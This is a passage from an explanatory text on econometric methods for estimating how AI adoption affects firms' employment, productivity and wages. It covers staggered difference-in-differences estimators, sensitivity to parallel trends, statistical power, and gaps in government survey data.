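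Agyekum's main test has this weakness because it averages the years 2023 to 2025 together. In the simulation, a firm gets a third of AI's eventual gain in the first year after adoption, two thirds in the second and all of it in the third. Even a firm that adopted in 2023 would therefore show only two thirds of its eventual gain in that average.

### Exposure and the comparison group

Agyekum scores a firm's exposure as the average exposure of its occupations, weighted by their shares of its payroll in 2019–21:

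$$E_f = \sum_o s_{fo}\, x_o$$

Here $s_{fo}$ is occupation $o$'s share of firm $f$'s payroll and $x_o$ is the occupation's exposure score. Suppose a firm spends 30 percent of its payroll on customer service staff, whose occupation scores 0.6, and the rest on occupations that score 0.2. Its exposure is 0.32. If it then replaces half of the customer service staff with a chatbot, its exposure based on the new payroll would be only 0.27. Using payroll from after firms adjust could therefore put the firm that responded most to AI in the comparison group.

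The regression compares firms within the same industry and year:

$$Y_{ft} = a_f + b_{jt} + \sum_{q=2}^{5}\ \sum_{k \neq 2022} \beta_{qk}\, \mathbf{1}\{q_f = q\}\,\mathbf{1}\{t = k\} + e_{ft}$$

This is the earlier event-study regression with firms in place of cities, except that $b_{jt}$ captures anything that affects all firms in industry $j$ in year $t$, such as a slump in advertising. Each $\beta_{qk}$ measures how much the outcome for firms in exposure group $q$ has changed since 2022, relative to the least exposed fifth of firms.

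Comparing insurers with many clerks to insurers with few makes parallel trends more believable but spillovers more likely, as when comparing similar occupations. Agyekum checks for spillovers by testing whether less exposed firms do worse when their local rivals are more exposed.

Firms in one industry share many shocks, so the standard errors should allow for this. The usual correction, called clustering, is unreliable with only about 40 industries. Agyekum's industry-level test falsely detected a pre-trend in five of 30 simulations that had none, when one or two false detections would be expected. The remedy is a wild cluster bootstrap, which generates many artificial datasets with no effect by randomly reversing the signs of the errors for whole industries, then counts how often a result as large as the real one appears.

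### Early signs of adjustment

A change can show up in hiring long before it shows up in total employment. Suppose a firm with 100 employees normally loses and replaces 20 a year. If it cuts hiring by a quarter, then after three months it has made 25 percent fewer hires than usual, but its workforce is only 1.25 percent smaller. Researchers also need data on departures, because a firm with fewer hires may be keeping its staff longer.

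Job advertisements can show what a firm intends, but they are ambiguous without data on hires, as their fall in Miami showed. They also list tasks only for new staff, so researchers would have to survey the same workplaces every year as well, ideally starting before they adopt AI. Data on spending on software, equipment and training would help to distinguish firms that have reorganised their work from those that have only bought subscriptions.

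Zumel Dumlao and colleagues provide an example from outside the labour market. They found no robust effect of ChatGPT on university grades. They also compared syllabuses for the same courses over time and found something that grades alone would not have revealed: instructors had been moving marks away from work that students could do with AI. This may be one reason grades hardly changed, although the shift began before ChatGPT, as courses returned to their pre-pandemic forms.

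Measuring more outcomes also raises the chance of a false finding. With six independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level is about 26 percent. Agyekum plans to use Holm's correction, which for six outcomes requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on.

### Firms that adopt in different years

The exposure comparison uses a single date, ChatGPT's release, but firms adopt AI in different years. Economists used to handle such staggered adoption with a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives each firm and each year its own level and estimates one effect of adoption. That estimate can be badly biased when the effect grows over time.

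Suppose AI lowers a firm's employment by 1 percent in the year of adoption and by 4 percent from the next year on. Without AI, employment would have stayed at 100. There are two equally large groups of firms:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2024 | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Adopted in 2025 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

From 2023 to 2024, early adopters lost 1 point and late adopters none, so the estimate is −1, which is correct. From 2024 to 2025, the regression uses the early adopters as a comparison group for the late ones. The late adopters lost 1 point and the early adopters 3, so the regression concludes that adoption raised employment by 2 points. It averages the two comparisons:

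$$\frac{-1 + 2}{2} = +0.5$$

A regression can show that AI increased employment even if AI reduced it at every firm. This can happen when the regression compares two groups of firms that have both adopted AI by the end of the comparison. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "forbidden" comparison. It also warns that the ordinary event-study regression has a related problem if early and late adopters respond differently, and can even show a pre-trend where there is none.

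Newer estimators compare adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted. In the method of Callaway and Sant'Anna, the effect in year $t$ on firms that adopted in year $g$ is

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,t} = (\bar{Y}_{g,t} - \bar{Y}_{g,g-1}) - (\bar{Y}_{C,t} - \bar{Y}_{C,g-1})$$

where $C$ is the set of firms that have not adopted by year $t$. The researcher then averages these effects by the number of years since adoption. If the example also had firms that never adopted and stayed at 100, the method would correctly give −1 for the year of adoption and −4 for the year after.

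The imputation method of Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess uses the same idea. It estimates firm and year levels only from data on firms that have not yet adopted AI, predicts what each adopter's employment would have been without it, and subtracts the prediction from the actual figure.

*How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 published results from 116 economics papers. Switching to a newer method changed the sign of the estimate in 12 to 15 percent of comparisons. Some of those changes were noise, and Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at only 0.7 to 2.4 percent. Standard errors were on average 9 percent larger with imputation and 40 percent larger with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. A study would need about twice as many firms to offset a 40 percent increase.

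The error may matter more for AI research than these figures suggest. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) repeated the exercise for business journals, where the treatment is often a firm's decision. The sign changed in 18 to 25 percent of comparisons. Disagreements were concentrated in studies with no never-treated units or with units that entered and left the data. AI studies are likely to have both problems as adoption spreads. However, the comparisons come from fewer than 30 papers, so a few unusual papers could strongly affect the results.

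These methods assume that a firm that adopts AI keeps using it. If some firms cancel after a year, the simplest solution is to keep counting them as adopters. The estimate is then the effect of having tried AI, including at firms that later stopped using it. None of the methods corrects for self-selection.

### From exposure to adoption

The exposure estimate avoids much of this self-selection, but it mixes adopters with non-adopters. Dividing it by the difference in adoption gives an estimate of AI's effect on the firms that adopted because they were more exposed:

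$$\rho = \frac{\text{effect of exposure on the outcome}}{\text{difference in adoption rates}}$$

In Agyekum's simulated data, 31.7 percent of the least exposed fifth of firms used AI, compared with 49.2 percent of the next fifth. Productivity rose by 1.35 percent more in the second group, so

$$\rho = \frac{1.35}{0.492 - 0.317} \approx 7.7 \text{ percent}$$

The ratio is valid only under the exclusion assumption that exposure affects the outcome only through a firm's own use of AI. This is a strong assumption for employment, because exposed firms also have more staff who can work from home and may lose business when their customers start using chatbots. Suppose employment falls by 2 percent more at exposed firms and adoption is 40 percentage points higher, so the ratio is −5 percent. If remote work caused half of the extra fall, AI's true effect on these adopters is −2.5 percent.

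A small difference in adoption magnifies any such error, as well as sampling noise. The standard error of Agyekum's ratio was 3.2 percentage points between the two least exposed fifths but 63.5 between the two most exposed, where adoption differed by only 6.5 points. The problem could be worse in real data, because only 19 percent of Canadian businesses were using AI in mid-2026, well below the lowest rate in the simulation. It is therefore better to report the exposure effect first and calculate the ratio only where adoption differs substantially.

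### Allowing for different trends

Exposed firms might have diverged from others in the same industry even if AI had not arrived. Testing for a pre-trend and proceeding if none is found, as many researchers do, can make the resulting bias worse, as *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2020) shows. This can happen because all the estimates are measured from the same baseline year. If employment at exposed firms was already declining and chance error makes the baseline look too high, the error will hide the earlier decline and exaggerate the later one.

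Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, instead ask how large a violation of parallel trends would have to be to overturn the result. One version limits each later change in the gap between the groups to $\bar{M}$ times the largest change before the shock. Suppose the employment gap between more and less exposed firms never moved by more than 0.8 points in a year before 2022. With $\bar{M} = 1$, unrelated causes could then have moved it by up to 1.6 points over two years. An estimate of −3.3 percent after two years becomes a range:

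$$-3.3 \pm 1.6 = -4.9 \text{ to } -1.7$$

The range reaches zero when $\bar{M}$ is about 2.1, the breakdown value. The full method also allows for sampling error, which lowers this value.

A longer window does not necessarily make a result more robust, because the allowed bias accumulates. On the first gradual curve, the effect keeps growing, but the breakdown value falls to 1.6 after five years and 1.1 after ten. On the slower, two-step curve, the breakdown value rises from 0.7 after two years to 1.0 after five, then falls to 0.9 after ten.

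Published AI results can be fragile by this standard. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, reports a breakdown value of 0.3 for its effect on daily comments. The payroll study of young workers would also have a low breakdown value. It can't be much above 0.9, because relative employment in exposed occupations fell slightly faster before ChatGPT's release than after it.

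If the groups were already drifting apart steadily, a second version fits better. It extends the old trend in a straight line and allows the slope to change by at most $M$ each year. Suppose employment at exposed firms had been falling by 0.5 points a year relative to the others, and the estimate after three years is −4.5 percent. The old trend accounts for −1.5 points, leaving −3.0. If $M$ is 0.1, the trend could have departed from the line by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 points over the three years, so the effect lies between −3.6 and −2.4. After ten years the margin would be 5.5 points in either direction, too wide to be very useful.

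### Reading a null result

A null result is informative only if the study could have detected the effect expected by that date. With the usual 5 percent test, the smallest effect that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

The table compares this minimum with the two-step curve, in which AI eventually cuts employment by 10 percent. The standard errors come from Agyekum's productivity estimates for the simulated early adopters, and those in an employment study would differ.

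| Years after adoption | Standard error, % | Smallest detectable effect, % | Expected fall in jobs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

This study would miss the effect about four times in ten after two years, but less than one time in ten by the third year. After that, the estimates become less precise because only the earliest adopters have been using AI for that long, which is another reason to keep collecting data after the first significant result.

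Once the results are in, the confidence interval is more useful than the minimum detectable effect. If the two-year estimate is −0.3 percent with a standard error of 0.5, the interval runs from −1.3 to +0.7 percent. This rules out the faster curve, on which employment would already be 3.3 percent lower, but not the two-step curve, although both lead to a 10 percent loss. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues report their near-zero result this way, ruling out a rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point grade scale, less than half the step from B− to B.

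The early signs can help when the interval is inconclusive. If employment is unchanged but adopters are hiring fewer people and listing different tasks, job losses may follow. If hiring, tasks and spending have not changed either, firms probably have not adjusted yet, and the null result is a poor guide to what will happen when they do.

### Questions that need a model

A firm panel can't measure how AI changes wages across the whole economy, because comparing firms removes any effect they all share. It also can't show what more capable AI will do, or how many displaced clerks could retrain for other jobs. Answering those questions requires a structural model, which starts from explicit assumptions about how people and firms behave and calculates outcomes that nobody has observed.

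*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) presents a model in which workers have five kinds of skill, choose occupations and learn on the job. AI can make workers faster at a task, take over the task, or make it simple enough for less skilled people to do. In the scenario with moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent and the ratio of high to low wages falls by 24 percent.

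That scenario assumes that everyone adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs that are higher for less skilled workers, the average wage gain shrinks to 0.3 percent, while the wage ratio still falls by 15 percent. Because one assumption changes the results this much, the 28 percent is not a reliable forecast. A firm panel could make such models more credible by measuring who adopts AI, how quickly, and at what cost.

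### Missing data

The United States does not publish the data this study needs. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag reviews the government's surveys and makes eleven proposals. The Annual Business Survey has large samples and detailed questions, but it includes questions about AI only in some years, and its data are about two years old when published. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey comes out every two weeks, but only 10 to 15 percent of firms respond.

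That survey also changed its question in November 2025, from whether a firm used AI to produce goods and services to whether it used AI in any business function. The share of firms reporting AI use jumped from 10 to 17 percent. A researcher who took adoption dates from the answers would count many firms as new adopters that month even though their use of AI had not changed.

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators include hires and departures, drawn from millions of unemployment insurance records, but not occupations. Goldschlag proposes adding occupations from tax returns or state records and linking firms' survey answers about AI to the same data. These two changes would help a study of firm adjustment most, because researchers could then score each firm's exposure from its earlier workforce and see whom it hired and lost after adopting AI.

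A group of US senators has asked for counts of the hires, job postings and layoffs that result directly from AI. Goldschlag supports trying such questions in the government's monthly survey of job openings, but expects the answers to become less reliable as firms make other changes around AI. An employer could answer accurately only if it knew how many people it would have hired without AI, which is what the study is meant to estimate. Asking whether the firm uses AI would be more useful.

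Canada has linked records of hires, departures and payroll by occupation. But its AI survey does not follow the same firms over time, so it gives only a partial history of when each firm adopted AI. Few firms could reliably recall in a new survey when their staff began using AI in 2023. AI companies' sales records would show when each firm first paid for it. Goldschlag proposes that statistical agencies match such records to their own data under existing privacy rules.
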